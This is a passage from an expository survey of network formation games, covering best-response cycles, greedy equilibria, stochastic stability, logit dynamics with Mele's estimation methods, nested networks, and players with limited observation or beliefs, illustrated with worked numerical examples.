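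In *The Price of Universal Temporal Reachability*, Bui-Xuan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) study networks whose links are active only at particular times. A message can travel from one link to the next only if the second is active later. Players choose when each of their links is active, and pay for their links and for the number of links their messages must pass through.

In a network of nine players with $\alpha \geq 3$, three players, Ann, Bob and Carol, can cycle by repeatedly buying and deleting links to the same target. Ann can reach the target through Carol's link, so she wants her own link only when Carol has none. Bob depends on Ann in the same way, and Carol on Bob. With three players, this means at least one is always dissatisfied. Suppose Ann and Carol have links at the start. Ann deletes hers, Bob buys one, Carol deletes hers, Ann buys one, Bob deletes his, and Carol buys one.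 Each move is a best response, and after these six they are back where they started.

The game has Nash networks, including a complete network in which every link is active at the same time. But Bui-Xuan and colleagues leave open whether some sequence of best responses always leads to a Nash network.

All these cycles are carefully constructed, and simulations suggest that players rarely run into them. Kawald and Lenzner ran several million trials from random starting networks and found no cycles. With greedy moves, $n$ players settled within $7n$ moves when they cared about summed distances and in fewer than $8n$ when they cared about the largest distance. Most final networks were stars at the link costs tested, from $n/10$ to $n$.

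This is good evidence about players who change one link at a time, but weaker evidence about full best responses, which Kawald and Lenzner did not simulate because computing them is too hard.

### A fixed number of links

Some computer networks limit how many links each node can have. A file-sharing network might do this to avoid being clogged by search requests. In *A bounded-degree network formation game*, Laoutaris, Rajaraman and colleagues gave each of $n$ players $k$ free one-way links, which the players use to minimize their total distance to everyone else. An unreachable player counts as very far away, so a best responder first reaches as many players as possible and only then shortens the distances.

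The first of these aims is easy to achieve. From any starting network, best responses lead within $O(n^2)$ steps to a network in which every player can reach every other. Laoutaris and colleagues showed that convergence to a Nash network is not guaranteed, because the players may keep changing their links forever after that. Their simulations suggest that some sequence of best responses always avoids cycling, though it may be very long.

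If all destinations matter equally, a Nash network exists for every $n$ and $k$, and in any such network one player's total distance is at most a little over twice another's. If some destinations matter more than others, there may be no Nash network, and determining whether one exists is NP-hard. Laoutaris and colleagues give an example with no Nash network, in which eleven players have one link each. Two of them want to reach each other, and each must choose between a left and a right route. Because of how the other players respond, one of the two succeeds only if they choose the same side and the other only if they choose different sides, so one of them always wants to switch.

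### How close greedy players come to a Nash network

If greedy players stop changing their links, they have reached a greedy equilibrium, a network in which no player can gain by buying, deleting or swapping one link. Every Nash network is a greedy equilibrium, but the reverse is not true, since a player might gain by changing several links at once.

For summed distances, Lenzner showed in *Greedy Selfish Network Creation* (2012) that this potential gain is limited. A player in a greedy equilibrium has at most three times the cost of a best response, and a greedy equilibrium that is a tree is already a Nash network. The limit comes from a similar problem, in which a company decides where to build warehouses. Opening a warehouse corresponds to buying a link, and customers' distance to the nearest warehouse to a player's distance to the others. Opening, closing or moving one warehouse at a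 time is known to lead to at most three times the lowest possible cost. The newcomer who got stuck at 13.5 instead of 13 was 4 per cent above the minimum, but Lenzner found greedy equilibria in which the gap is about 50 per cent.

When players minimise their largest distance, no such limit holds, and the gap can grow in proportion to the number of players. If several players are equally far away in different directions, a link towards only one of them leaves the largest distance unchanged. Links towards all of them might be well worth their cost, but a greedy player never buys the first because it brings no benefit on its own.

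The gap also matters in *Network Creation Games with 2-Neighborhood Maximization*. One of its greedy equilibria has three groups of ten players, called left, middle and right. Each middle player pays for links to one left and one right player, forming a trio, and each left player pays for links to the nine right players in the other trios.

At $\alpha = 1.8$, a left player with nine links has everyone within two links and a total cost of 16.2. Deleting any one link would save 1.8 but put two players out of range. However, the player could replace all nine links with two, one to another left player and one to the right player in that player's trio. This would put eight middle players out of range but reduce the total cost to 11.6.

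The network has 110 links, while a star would need only 29. In larger versions, the number of links grows with the square of the number of players, so the total cost can exceed the star's by a factor proportional to $n$. The empty network, which is a Nash network at this link cost, is also worse than the star by a factor proportional to $n$. The costliest connected Nash networks found so far exceed the star's cost by a factor of only about $\log(n/\alpha)$, but nobody has proved that worse ones don't exist.

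## Mistakes, random tastes and long-run outcomes

Players who never make mistakes stay in the first stable network they reach, however bad it is. But people do make mistakes, and a few in a row can move a group from one stable network to another. Some of these networks are harder to leave by accident, so in the long run the group spends more time in them.

### One long-run distribution

Jackson and Watts added errors to their one-link process. After each randomly chosen pair has decided about its link, the link flips with small probability $\varepsilon$, which deletes an existing link or adds a missing one. Tercieux and Vannetelbosch list several possible causes. Something outside the players' control may interfere, players may miscalculate, or players with limited information may experiment to see whether a change would help.

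With errors, no network is absorbing, because the group can get from any network to any other, by errors alone if necessary. It can also stay in the same network from one period to the next. A Markov chain with finitely many states and these two properties has exactly one long-run distribution, so the long-run share of time the group spends in each network does not depend on where it started. A network is stochastically stable if this share approaches a positive limit as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero.

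### Counting errors

The resistance from one network to another is the smallest number of errors needed to move from the first to the second. Changes that players intend count as zero, so an improving path has zero resistance.

In a tree rooted at a network $g$, every other network has one arrow to another network, and following the arrows always leads to $g$. The tree's total resistance is the sum of the resistances between the networks its arrows join. The resistance of $g$ is the lowest total among all trees rooted at $g$. Jackson and Watts showed that the stochastically stable networks are those with the lowest resistance.

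By a general result on Markov chains, the long-run share of $g$ is proportional to a sum over all trees rooted at $g$, in which each tree contributes the product of the probabilities of its one-period moves. A move that requires an error has probability proportional to $\varepsilon$, so a tree with $k$ errors contributes a term of order $\varepsilon^k$. When $\varepsilon$ is small, the trees with the fewest errors outweigh all the others.

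Only stable networks and closed cycles matter, since improving paths lead from every other network to one of them without errors. Players also move around a closed cycle without errors, so either all of its networks are stochastically stable or none are.

### The worse of two stable networks

Tercieux and Vannetelbosch give an example in which errors favour the worse network. Four players earn 10 each if there are no links. Otherwise, each player with a link earns the total number of links in the network, and a player without one earns nothing.

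| Links in the network | Each linked player earns | Each unlinked player earns | Changes players want |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10 | none |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | cut the link or add another |
| 2 to 5 | 2 to 5 | 0 | add another |
| 6 | 6 | – | none |

The empty and complete networks are both pairwise stable, but one accidental link is enough to leave the empty network. Once it forms, the other five pairs want to link, because linking would raise each player's payoff from 0 or 1 to 2. After a second link forms, no player wants to cut a link, and the players add links until the network is complete.

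Returning to the empty network takes five errors. If errors remove only four of the six links, the players put them back. Two linked players want to cut their link only when it is the last one left, because cutting it then raises their payoffs from 1 to 10.

The minimum-resistance tree rooted at the complete network therefore has resistance 1, and the one rooted at the empty network has resistance 5. The complete network is the only stochastically stable one, although each player gets 6 there instead of the 10 they would get in the empty network. The result would be the same if each player got 1,000 in the empty network, because resistance depends on how many errors are needed, not on how much payoff players lose by making them.

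### A shortcut

The tree method is usually impractical for larger groups. An efficient algorithm can find the tree with the lowest total resistance once all the resistances are known, but even ten players can have millions of stable networks, too many to compute every resistance between them.

Tercieux and Vannetelbosch therefore proposed a test that requires no trees. A network is ½-pairwise stable if every improving path leads back to it after any change to at most half of all possible links (rounded up if the number of possible links is odd). The complete network in the example passes because changing up to three of its six links leaves at least three, and the players then rebuild the rest.

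At most one network can pass this test. If two did, some network between them would differ from each by no more than half of all possible links, and its improving paths would have to end at both, which is impossible.

A ½-pairwise stable network is also the only stochastically stable one. Leaving it takes errors in more than half of all links, while reaching it from any other network takes errors in at most half, since that many are enough to bring the group close enough to return without further errors. In a tree rooted at another network, we can therefore remove the arrow that leaves the ½-pairwise stable network and add an arrow to it from the old root. This gives a tree rooted at the ½-pairwise stable network that requires fewer errors in total.

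Sometimes no network is ½-pairwise stable. In another example, each of four players with a link earns the square of the number of links in the network, minus $c$ for each of their own links. Unlinked players earn nothing. Both the empty and the complete network are stable when $c$ is between 1 and 11. The complete network is ½-pairwise stable if $c$ is below 5, and the empty network if $c$ is above 7. Between those values, a line of four players can gain or lose a link, because the two end players want to link to each other and the two in the middle want to cut a link. At $c = 6$, it takes three errors to get from either stable network to the other, so both are stochastically stable.

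For such cases, Tercieux and Vannetelbosch define a ½-pairwise stable set of networks, which always exists and contains every stochastically stable network. The set may also contain other networks, so it narrows down which networks are stochastically stable but doesn't always identify them exactly.

### How long the long run is

Stochastic stability describes shares of time in a process that never ends, and the wait for the errors that move players from one network to another can be very long. In the example where the empty network has a payoff of 10, suppose $\varepsilon$ is 1 per cent. Players who start with no links wait 100 periods on average for the first accidental link. They are then five times as likely to add a second link as to cut the first, so they take about 120 periods on average to leave the empty network without soon returning. Getting back takes about 12 billion periods,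 because they keep repairing the damage before five errors accumulate. In the long run, they spend about one period in 100 million without any links.

This prediction would be reasonable for a real group, since 120 periods is not long. Such predictions are less useful when the other stable network is also hard to leave. At $c = 8$ in the second example, errors select the empty network, where everyone earns 0, over the complete network, where everyone earns 12. Leaving the complete network takes two errors, and a group that starts there stays for a little over 3,000 periods on average if $\varepsilon$ is 1 per cent, or about 300,000 if it is 0.1 per cent. Rarer errors therefore make the long-run prediction sharper, but the group takes longer to reach the predicted network. If leaving took ten errors, the wait at 1 per cent would be on the order of $10^{20}$ periods.

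### When costly mistakes are rarer

The result also depends on which mistakes are likely, as Watts and Jackson (2001) warn in *On the Formation of Interaction Networks in Social Coordination Games*, citing work by Bergin and Lipman. Watts and Jackson give an example in which players in a star network choose between two technologies and want to match their partners. Both technologies can survive in the long run if every error is equally likely. Young had found that only one survives if errors are rarer the more they reduce a player's payoff.

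The same change reverses the outcome in the example with payoffs of 10 and 6. Suppose that a mistake that lowers a player's payoff by $x$ has a probability proportional to $e^{-x/s}$, where $s$ measures how error-prone players are. Two players who form the first link by mistake lose 9 each. Leaving the complete network takes five mistaken cuts, but a player who keeps another link loses only 1 from a cut, so the losses total 5. When $s$ is small, five mistakes that each lose 1 are more likely than one that loses 9, since $e^{-5/s}$ is much larger than $e^{-9/s}$. Errors now select the empty network, where everyone earns 10.

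Assuming that all errors are equally likely makes sense for accidents such as a lost phone number. If errors come from miscalculation, though, players should rarely overlook a loss of 9. The theory can predict different networks depending on which assumption it uses.

### Random tastes

An apparent mistake may be a temporary change in taste. In an example from *A Structural Model of Segregation in Social Networks* (Mele, 2010), John meets Liz when he is in a bad mood and doesn't befriend her, though he normally would. *A Structural Model of Dense Network Formation* (Mele, 2017) develops the theory further.

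Mele's players are students who name their friends, so links are unilateral and have a direction. Each period, one student meets another and decides whether to name them as a friend. Every such meeting has a positive probability, which may depend on the students' characteristics and their other links. If John names Liz, his payoff from the link has four parts:

- a direct value, which depends on both students' characteristics, such as race, gender and grade;
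- an extra value if Liz also names John;
- a value for each friend of Liz's, since they become friends of a friend;
- a value for each student who names John, because he now connects them to Liz.

John chooses myopically, but one random shock affects his payoff with the link and another his payoff without it. Mele assumes that the shocks have a particular bell-like distribution, called extreme value, which leads to the logit formula. If the link changes John's payoff by $\Delta$ before the shocks, he chooses to have it with probability

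$$\frac{e^{\Delta}}{1+e^{\Delta}}.$$

A link that changes nothing is a coin toss, while one with $\Delta = 3$ forms about 95 per cent of the time.

### From a potential to probabilities

Suppose the game has an exact potential $Q$, a function that changes by exactly as much as the payoff of the player who changes a link. The long-run probability of network $g$ is then

$$\pi(g) = \frac{e^{Q(g)}}{\sum_{h} e^{Q(h)}},$$

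where the sum runs over all possible networks.

To see why, take two networks that differ only in John's link to Liz, $g_1$ with the link and $g_0$ without it. Let $\rho$ be the probability that John meets Liz, which Mele assumes is the same in both. The probability of being at $g_0$ and moving to $g_1$ is

$$\pi(g_0)\,\rho\,\frac{e^{\Delta}}{1+e^{\Delta}},$$

and the probability of being at $g_1$ and moving to $g_0$ is

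$$\pi(g_1)\,\rho\,\frac{1}{1+e^{\Delta}}.$$

Since $\Delta = Q(g_1) - Q(g_0)$, the formula for $\pi$ gives $\pi(g_1) = e^{\Delta}\pi(g_0)$, so the two probabilities are equal. This holds for every pair of networks that differ by one link. Each network therefore gains as much probability as it loses, so the distribution stays the same from one period to the next. It is the only such distribution, because shocks can eventually take the students from any network to any other.

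In a trade example from Betancourt's *The Strength of Local Structures in Decentralized Network Formation*, two firms can each pay 1 to signal that they want to trade. If both signal, each gets 1.5 from the trade. The potential is 1.5 if they trade and 0 otherwise, minus 1 for each signal. If we divide all payoffs by $s$, shocks rarely matter when $s$ is small.

| Signals | Firm 1 earns | Firm 2 earns | Potential | Share of time, $s = 1$ | Share of time, $s = 0.1$ |
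|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 42.7% | 99.3% |
| firm 1 only | −1 | 0 | −1 | 15.7% | below 0.01% |
| firm 2 only | 0 | −1 | −1 | 15.7% | below 0.01% |
| both | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 25.9% | 0.7% |

Both firms would be better off trading, and neither would want to stop. But one firm must pay 1 and get nothing to start trading, while one firm only has to give up 0.5 to stop. The firms therefore spend most of their time not trading, and almost all of it when shocks are small. In general, as shocks vanish, the long-run distribution concentrates on the networks with the highest potential, which need not have the highest total payoff.

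A potential exists only under strong conditions. Betancourt shows that any payoffs can be broken down into the values that players put on particular sets of links, such as a pair of mutual signals. An exact potential exists if and only if everyone who has formed a link in such a set values that set equally. If trade were worth 1.5 to one firm and 3 to the other, no exact potential would exist. The process would still have a single long-run distribution, but the formula above would not give it.

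In Mele's model, this means a mutual friendship must have the same extra value for both students. John must also value connecting another student to Liz exactly as much as that student values the connection. Mele argues that the first condition is not too strong, because the two students can still differ in how much they value the friendship overall. The second is harder to believe, since it requires John to take full account of someone else's benefit.

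The method extends to bilateral links if the two players can pay each other. *Tractable and Consistent Random Graph Models* (2012) gives a potential function for players who link whenever their combined gain is positive.

### What one observed network can reveal

Mele assumes that each part of a student's payoff is a sum of known characteristics, each multiplied by an unknown parameter. The potential is then a weighted sum of counts, such as the number of links between students of the same race, the number of mutual links and the number of friends of friends. Statisticians call a distribution of this form an exponential random graph, and had long used it to describe networks without saying why links form. In Mele's model, the weights are the values that students put on different kinds of links.

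Researchers can therefore choose the weights that make the observed network most likely. A single observation suffices if the group has been changing its links long enough for the network to be a draw from the long-run distribution. *A model of inter-organizational network formation* (2021) makes the same assumption about links between firms.

In the 2010 paper, Mele applied the method to 1,139 students in 14 American schools. The results suggest that white students valued a friend of the same race less in schools with a higher share of white students, while African American students valued one more in schools with a higher share of African American students.

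Mele then used the estimates to predict what would happen if students moved between a school that was 98 per cent white and one that was 96 per cent black. Predicted segregation was highest when the school was mixed. Reducing the share of white students from 90 to 80 per cent was predicted to raise an index of segregation by 0.20, on a scale where 0 means that friendships do not depend on race and 1 means that there are no friendships between racial groups. Such a prediction needs a model of choice, because a description of present friendships does not show how they would change. But it also relies on students behaving myopically and on their tastes staying the same after the move.

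The main difficulty is computing the denominator of the formula for $\pi$, which sums over all possible networks. The largest school had 181 students, but even ten students have $2^{90}$ possible networks when links are unilateral. A computer that evaluated a trillion networks per second would need almost 40 million years to compute the sum for those ten.

Simulating networks avoids this sum. Suppose the current guess for the weights is $\theta$ and the observed network is $g$. Mele's algorithm proposes a new guess $\theta'$ and simulates a network $g'$ from it. It then calculates

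$$\frac{e^{Q(g,\theta')}\,e^{Q(g',\theta)}}{e^{Q(g,\theta)}\,e^{Q(g',\theta')}},$$

which shows how much likelier the two networks would be if their weights were swapped. Both denominators would appear once above the line and once below, so they cancel. The algorithm accepts the new guess with a probability equal to this ratio, or always if the ratio exceeds 1, after adjusting for what the researcher believed beforehand and how it proposes guesses. The guesses it visits most often are the most plausible. Everything depends on $g'$ being a good draw from the long-run distribution, however, and that can fail in large networks.

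### Large networks and sudden jumps

In a large group, the number of possible networks affects the outcome as well as their payoffs. Far more networks have about half of all possible links than have nearly all or nearly none. Among $N$ players, the number of networks in which a share $\rho$ of the possible links exists is roughly $e^{N^2 H(\rho)}$, where

$$H(\rho) = -\rho \ln \rho - (1-\rho)\ln(1-\rho)$$

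is highest at one half. Random shocks therefore pull the network towards a density of 50 per cent, and payoffs pull it towards the highest potential.

Betancourt studied payoffs that come from small structures, each worth the same wherever it appears. If all structures of two or more links have positive value, a large network almost always has the density that maximises the sum of $H(\rho)$ and the potential per $N^2$. Otherwise, its links look as if they formed independently.

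For example, suppose firms benefit only from belonging to a supply chain of $\ell$ firms, and links are free. A chain has $\ell - 1$ links, so the typical density maximises

$$w\rho^{\ell-1} + H(\rho),$$

where $w$ is the value of a chain relative to the shocks. With chains of five firms, the density rises smoothly from 50 per cent towards 100 per cent as $w$ increases. With seven or nine firms, it jumps. For nine, the formula gives a jump from about 51 to 99.5 per cent when $w$ reaches 0.69.

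The complete network is the only Nash network in this example, yet firms stay far from it as long as $w$ is below that value. At a density of one half, the chance that all eight links of a particular chain exist is 1 in 256. One more link is then worth very little, so whether it forms depends on the shocks. Links are worth more near the complete network, where almost every link completes many chains.

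Betancourt also reports a jump in the trade example, but that seems to be wrong. A jump requires links whose value depends on what other pairs do. Each pair of firms in this example decides independently, and the shares of time in the table change smoothly with the value of trade.

The same mathematics limits what researchers can learn from one large network. Suppose each student values a link at $\alpha$ on its own, and $\beta$ measures how much links add to each other's value. The typical density $\mu$ then satisfies

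$$\mu = \frac{e^{\alpha + 2\beta\mu}}{1+e^{\alpha + 2\beta\mu}}.$$

A density of 20 per cent fits both $\alpha = -1.39$ with $\beta = 0$, where other people's links don't matter, and $\alpha = -1.79$ with $\beta = 1$. Mele proved that if no link lowers the value of another, a large network is indistinguishable from one with independent links. Researchers can recover the parameters only if at least one effect of one link on another's value is negative and large enough.

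Simulations can also get stuck. For $\alpha = -3$ and $\beta = 3$, densities of 7 and 93 per cent both satisfy the equation. Mele (2017), in the *Supplement to "A Structural Model of Dense Network Formation"*, found that a simulation that changed one link at a time ended at one density or the other depending on where it started. The time needed to move between them grows exponentially with the size of the network. Mele therefore let the simulation occasionally change many links at once, such as all of one student's links or every link in the network.

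That fixes the computation, but real students cannot replace every friendship in the school at once. If they change one link at a time, as the model assumes, their network may also stay near its starting density for longer than the school exists. The network would then not be a draw from the long-run distribution, as the estimation requires it to be.

There are several ways to rely less on one large network or on simulation:

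- According to *Discrete Games in Endogenous Networks* (2017), identifying the parameters is straightforward if researchers observe many separate networks.
- *Strategic formation of collaborative networks* (2021) follows the same players over time and fits a logit formula to their successive decisions, which avoids the assumptions about symmetric tastes needed for a potential.
- Mele and Zhu, in *Approximate Variational Estimation for a Model of Network Formation*, replace the simulation with a direct approximation of the denominator and calculate bounds on its error.

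These large-network results also imply networks that are too dense, because each player is linked to a fixed share of everyone else. Even a density of 1 per cent would mean 10,000 friends in a city of a million. Mele's *A Structural Model of Homophily and Clustering in Social Networks* instead places players in communities that the researcher cannot see, which leads to sparse networks with many links inside each community.

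Leung and Moon (2026) found conditions under which a single sparse network contains enough information for standard statistical inference. People must rarely link to others very different from themselves, and one link must not affect others so strongly that the effects spread across the network. Distant parts of the network then act almost like separate samples. People must also not coordinate on a stable network through a common signal. Myopic best-response dynamics meet this condition because people react only to what is happening around them.

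### Linking to the most central player

Some real networks have a pattern that would not arise if links formed independently. In the American interbank payment system Fedwire, the average bank had links with 15 others while a few had links with thousands, and small banks dealt mainly with large ones. König, Tessone and Zenou (2012), in *Nestedness in Networks*, call such a network nested, meaning that a player's partners are also partners of every player who has more links. A star is nested, but a line of four players is not, because each of the two middle players has a partner that the other lacks.

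In their model, players choose how much effort to put into an activity, such as lending, and effort is more rewarding when their partners also make an effort. Player $i$ earns

$$x_i - \tfrac{1}{2}x_i^2 + \lambda \sum_{j} x_i x_j ,$$

where $x_i$ is the player's effort, the sum runs over $i$'s partners and $\lambda$ is the strength of the effect between partners. The best effort is $1 + \lambda$ times the partners' total effort. If $\lambda$ is small enough, everyone's efforts settle at levels equal to their Bonacich centrality, a measure that counts all the routes through the network starting from a player and gives longer routes less weight. A player's payoff is then half the square of their centrality.

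From time to time, a player gets the chance to form a link and chooses the partner who would raise their payoff the most, apart from occasional logit errors. The other player always accepts, because a link costs nothing and benefits both. The network would become complete if links never ended, but they end at random times, and the least valuable ones tend to end first.

Suppose there are four players and $\lambda = 0.2$, with player 1 linked to players 2 and 3, and player 4 unlinked. If player 4 chooses a link, linking to player 1 gives it a payoff of 0.93, compared with 0.87 for linking to 2 or 3. Player 4 therefore links to player 1, the most central player, and forms a star. If player 2 chooses instead, linking to player 3 gives it 1.39, compared with 1.25 for linking to player 4, because player 3 is already more active. Player 2 therefore links to player 3 and forms a triangle, which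 is also nested. In the connections model, player 2 would have linked to player 4 and formed a line.

The same argument applies to larger groups. In a nested network, players with more links are also more central, and everyone's partners are the most central players available. Someone who adds a link chooses the next most central player, and someone who loses a link tends to lose the least central partner, so both changes preserve the nesting. König and colleagues proved that as errors vanish, the process leads to nested networks from any starting point. The result still holds if links have a small enough cost.

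Gains and losses of links reinforce themselves. A player who loses a link becomes less central, so their remaining links are more likely to end. The network resembles a star when new links are rare compared with losses and is close to complete when they are common, with a sharp change between the two.

König and colleagues compared the model with four real networks: Austrian banks, banking between countries, world trade and the arms trade. All four were strongly nested, and the model fitted them reasonably well with few parameters. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that banks or countries choose their partners myopically. Belhaj, Bervoets and Deroïan (2014) showed that efficient networks are also nested when links are costly and players have payoffs of this kind. A planner who designed the network to maximise total payoffs would therefore also produce a nested one.

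## Agents who see only part of the network

In König and colleagues' model, players always pick the best available partner, which requires them to know every link in the network. Real people rarely know much beyond their friends' friends. Some game theorists have relaxed this requirement by letting players see only nearby links, others by letting them guess who would agree to a link, and others by assuming they know only the payoffs from their own past choices.

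### Trying out nearby links

A player's observation radius is how far they can see into the network, measured in links. At radius two, for example, a player sees their friends, their friends' friends and all the links among these people.

Cord-Landwehr and Lenzner (2015), in *Network Creation Games*, added an observation radius $k$ to the game in which players minimise the cost of their links, at $\alpha$ each, plus their summed distance to everyone else. Players see only the network within distance $k$ and can link only to players they see. They can still try out a change, for example by sending messages, and learn how it would affect their total cost. They then choose the best change, as would a player who saw the whole network but could link only to players within distance $k$.

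Finding a best response remains NP-hard when players have fewer possible partners, even at $k = 1$, where they can only delete links. For example, when $\alpha$ is between 1 and 2, a newcomer who already owns links to everyone must find a smallest dominating set to decide which links to keep.

At $k = 1$, the process always stops because players eventually run out of links to delete, but it can stop at a very inefficient network, such as a long line. At larger $k$, best responses can cycle. For $k = 2$ and $\alpha$ between 2 and 3, Cord-Landwehr and Lenzner found a cycle of twelve moves that players can enter even from a tree. In one of these moves, a player links to someone two links away, although someone three links away would be a better choice. A player with $k = 3$ would choose differently, so this cycle doesn't occur there, but they found another for $k = 3$, and cycles exist at every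 larger $k$ too. If players start from a tree and can only swap links, they still settle within $O(n^3)$ swaps, because every improving swap they make would also be an improvement for a player who sees the whole network.

Limited sight can also preserve inefficient trees. Suppose that 1,023 players form a tree with ten levels, in which each player above the bottom level pays for links to two players on the level below. Let $\alpha = 1{,}023$ and $k = 2$. A player at the bottom could link to the player two levels up, which would bring 1,020 players one step closer, but the link costs slightly more than this saves. Nobody else can gain either, so the tree is stable. With full sight, the same player could link to the top and reduce their total distance to the others by more than 6,000.

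The tree's total cost is about five times that of a star. With a million players and $\alpha$ again equal to $n$, it would be almost twelve times. In general, Cord-Landwehr and Lenzner showed that a stable tree can cost more than a star by a factor proportional to $\log(n)/k$. When players see the whole network, this factor stays below a fixed limit.

For some link costs $\alpha$, players who see only a few links away have the same stable networks as players who see the whole network. A radius of six is enough if $\alpha$ is between 1 and $\sqrt{n/2}$, which is about 707 for a million players. A radius of two is enough if $\alpha$ is at least $12n\log n$.

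### Assuming the worst about everyone else

Players who can try out a link learn how it affects their distance to people they cannot see. Bilò and colleagues had earlier studied players who cannot try out links and who assume the worst about the rest of the network. The stable networks these players form can be much less efficient. *Network Creation Games with Local Information and Edge Swaps* (Yamauchi and Yoshimura, 2019) applies the same worst-case assumption to players who can only swap links. A player makes a swap only if it would reduce their total distance to the other players in every network consistent with what they see.

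At $k = 2$, nobody swaps links. If Ann replaces her link to Bob with one to his friend Carol, Carol becomes one step closer and Bob one step farther away. There may be many people beyond Carol or none, so Ann cannot be sure to gain. Every network is therefore stable, including a line.

Very long networks can still be stable at $k = 3$. Suppose each player on a long line has a side branch, made up of one player linked to the line and three others linked to that player. The two players at the ends of the line have two such branches each. Ann, in the middle of the line, could swap her link to the next player for one to the player after that. This would take her farther from the three players at the end of the next player's side branch. They are three links away, which is the farthest she can see, so she can't rule out that thousands of other players are connected behind them. She therefore refuses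 to swap, and no other player is sure to gain from a swap either.

At $k = 4$, Ann can see that there are no players beyond those three. The swap would take her one step farther from five players and one step closer to at least eight, so she makes it. Yamauchi and Yoshimura proved that if players start from a tree and see at least four links away, the largest distance between two players in any stable network stays below a fixed limit, however many players there are.

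Pessimistic players also always reach a stable network if they start from a tree and move one at a time. A swap that helps in the worst case also helps in the actual network, so Lenzner's result for players who see the whole network still applies. Optimistic players, who assume the best about what they cannot see, have efficient stable networks even at $k = 2$ or 3. But some of their swaps turn out to be mistakes, and their moves can cycle.

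In *Dynamics for network formation games* (2009), Arcaute Aizpuru studied communication networks in which nodes make myopic best responses but can link only within a restricted neighbourhood. The loss of efficiency can be proportional to the number of nodes. But if a single node looks one step ahead, the process settles with probability one, and the loss can stay below a fixed limit.

### Brokers who overestimate their importance

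In the creation game, players do worse the farther they are from people they cannot see. A different model suits people who care about how important they think they are. *Bridging Network Gaps Under Limited Perception* (Cabau and Tenev, 2026) studies players who want to be brokers, people whom others depend on to stay connected.

Let $c_i$ be the number of pairs of other players who would lose all connection to each other if player $i$ left. Player $i$'s payoff is their share of all such brokerage in the part of the network they see:

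$$u_i = \frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j},$$

or zero if nobody is a broker. Links cost nothing.

With five players in a line, 1–2–3–4–5, the payoffs depend on the observation radius:

| Radius | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 4 | Player 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Full sight | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 |

Players who see the whole network know that player 2 connects player 1 to each of the other three, player 4 does the same for player 5, and player 3 connects the two players on one side to the two on the other. Players 2 and 4 therefore connect 3 pairs each and player 3 connects 4, so players 2 and 4 each have a share of 0.3 and player 3 has 0.4. At radius two, player 2 does not see player 5 and thinks the network is a line of four, in which players 2 and 3 are equally important. At radius one, players 2, 3 and 4 each see only their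 two neighbours and believe they are the only broker.

Seeing more of the network can make a player feel either less or more important. Suppose that Ann is in a ring of seven and also has a link to an eighth player. At radius one, she sees three neighbours who need her to reach each other, and her payoff is 1. At radius two, she sees that her neighbours in the ring also connect her to others, and her payoff falls to 0.5. At radius three, she sees the whole ring. Its members can reach each other in either direction, so Ann is the only broker, connecting the eighth player to everyone else, and her payoff returns to 1.

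Limited sight can also keep two star centres from linking. Suppose one star has five players and a separate star has four. At any finite radius, each centre sees only its own star and earns 1, the highest possible payoff. At radius two, a link would make each centre see the other as a rival, and their payoffs would fall to 0.55 for the centre of the larger star and 0.45 for the other. With full sight, they would know that they have 67 and 33 per cent of the brokerage, respectively. The centre of the smaller star would then want the link, but the centre of the larger star would still refuse.

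The two stars are not stable, however, because their outer players earn nothing. If an outer player from one star links to an outer player from the other, both become brokers. At radius one, the centres would still earn 1 after this link forms and would have no reason to link.

One might expect a wider radius either to rule out some stable networks or to add new ones. Cabau and Tenev showed that it can do both:

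- A ring of twelve is stable at radius one, where every player believes that they are the only broker. At radius two, each sees a line of five and earns 0.4. Two players who share a neighbour can bypass that neighbour by linking, which raises their payoffs to $6/14$, or about 0.43.
- A ring of six next to a separate group of six who are all linked to each other is stable at radius two but not at radius one. Nobody in the second group is a broker, so each would gain from a link to the ring. At radius one, a player in the ring earns 1 with or without the link and does not object. At radius two, the link would reveal so much competition that the ring player's payoff would fall from 0.4 to 0.394, so they refuse.

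Star networks are stable however far players can see along the network. When players see the whole network, at most one player in a stable network has a positive payoff, because any other broker would gain by helping players bypass rival brokers.

### Beliefs about who would agree

Players may also not know whether others want to link to them. Two people who would both gain from a link may then each wait for the other to propose it. *Building social networks under consent* (Gilles, 2019) describes monadic stability, a solution that Gilles developed with Sarangi. Each player expects another to agree to a link unless the other would lose from it, with all other links unchanged. To form these beliefs, a player needs to know only whether each other player would lose from a link with them, not everyone's payoff in every network.

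A network is weakly monadically stable if all players' proposals are best responses to these beliefs. It is monadically stable if the beliefs are also true. Gilles gives a three-player example in which proposing a link costs 1, whether or not the other player proposes it too. The table shows payoffs after subtracting the cost of the links that form.

| Network | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
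| no links | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {12} | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| {13} | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| {23} | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| {12, 13} | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| {12, 23} | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| {13, 23} | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| all three | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Suppose there are no links. Player 3 would gain from a link to player 1, and player 2 would lose nothing. Player 1 therefore expects both to agree and proposes to both, hoping to earn 1. But either link on its own would cost player 1 more than it brings, so players 2 and 3 do not expect these proposals and make none themselves. No link forms, and player 1 pays 2 and gains nothing. All three players choose a best response to their beliefs, but player 1's beliefs are false. The empty network is therefore only weakly monadically stable. The complete network is the only one in which every belief is true.

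If proposals are costly, a network is monadically stable exactly when no player gains by cutting one or more of their own links, and adding any missing link would make both of its players worse off. To see why the second condition is necessary, suppose Ann would not lose from adding a missing link to Bob. Bob then expects her to propose it. For his belief to be true, she must propose, and because proposals are costly, she does so only if she expects Bob to agree. If her belief is also true, both propose and the link forms, so it cannot be missing.

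Gilles and Sarangi (2005), in *Stable Networks and Convex Payoffs*, call a network that meets both conditions strictly pairwise stable. They use an example to show why the first condition must cover cutting several links at once. A player in a complete three-player network earns 1, and cutting either link alone would reduce this to 0, but cutting both would raise it to 5.

The second condition excludes some networks that seem likely to last. In the connections model with $\delta = 0.5$ and $c = 0.55$, suppose that five players form a circle and a sixth has no links. The sixth would gain 0.7 from a link to any member of the circle, but that member would lose 0.05 and so would refuse. This network is pairwise stable, but it is not monadically stable because the members of the circle expect the sixth player to propose a link. The sixth player never does, knowing that they would refuse. This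 false belief gives no one an obvious reason to change the network.

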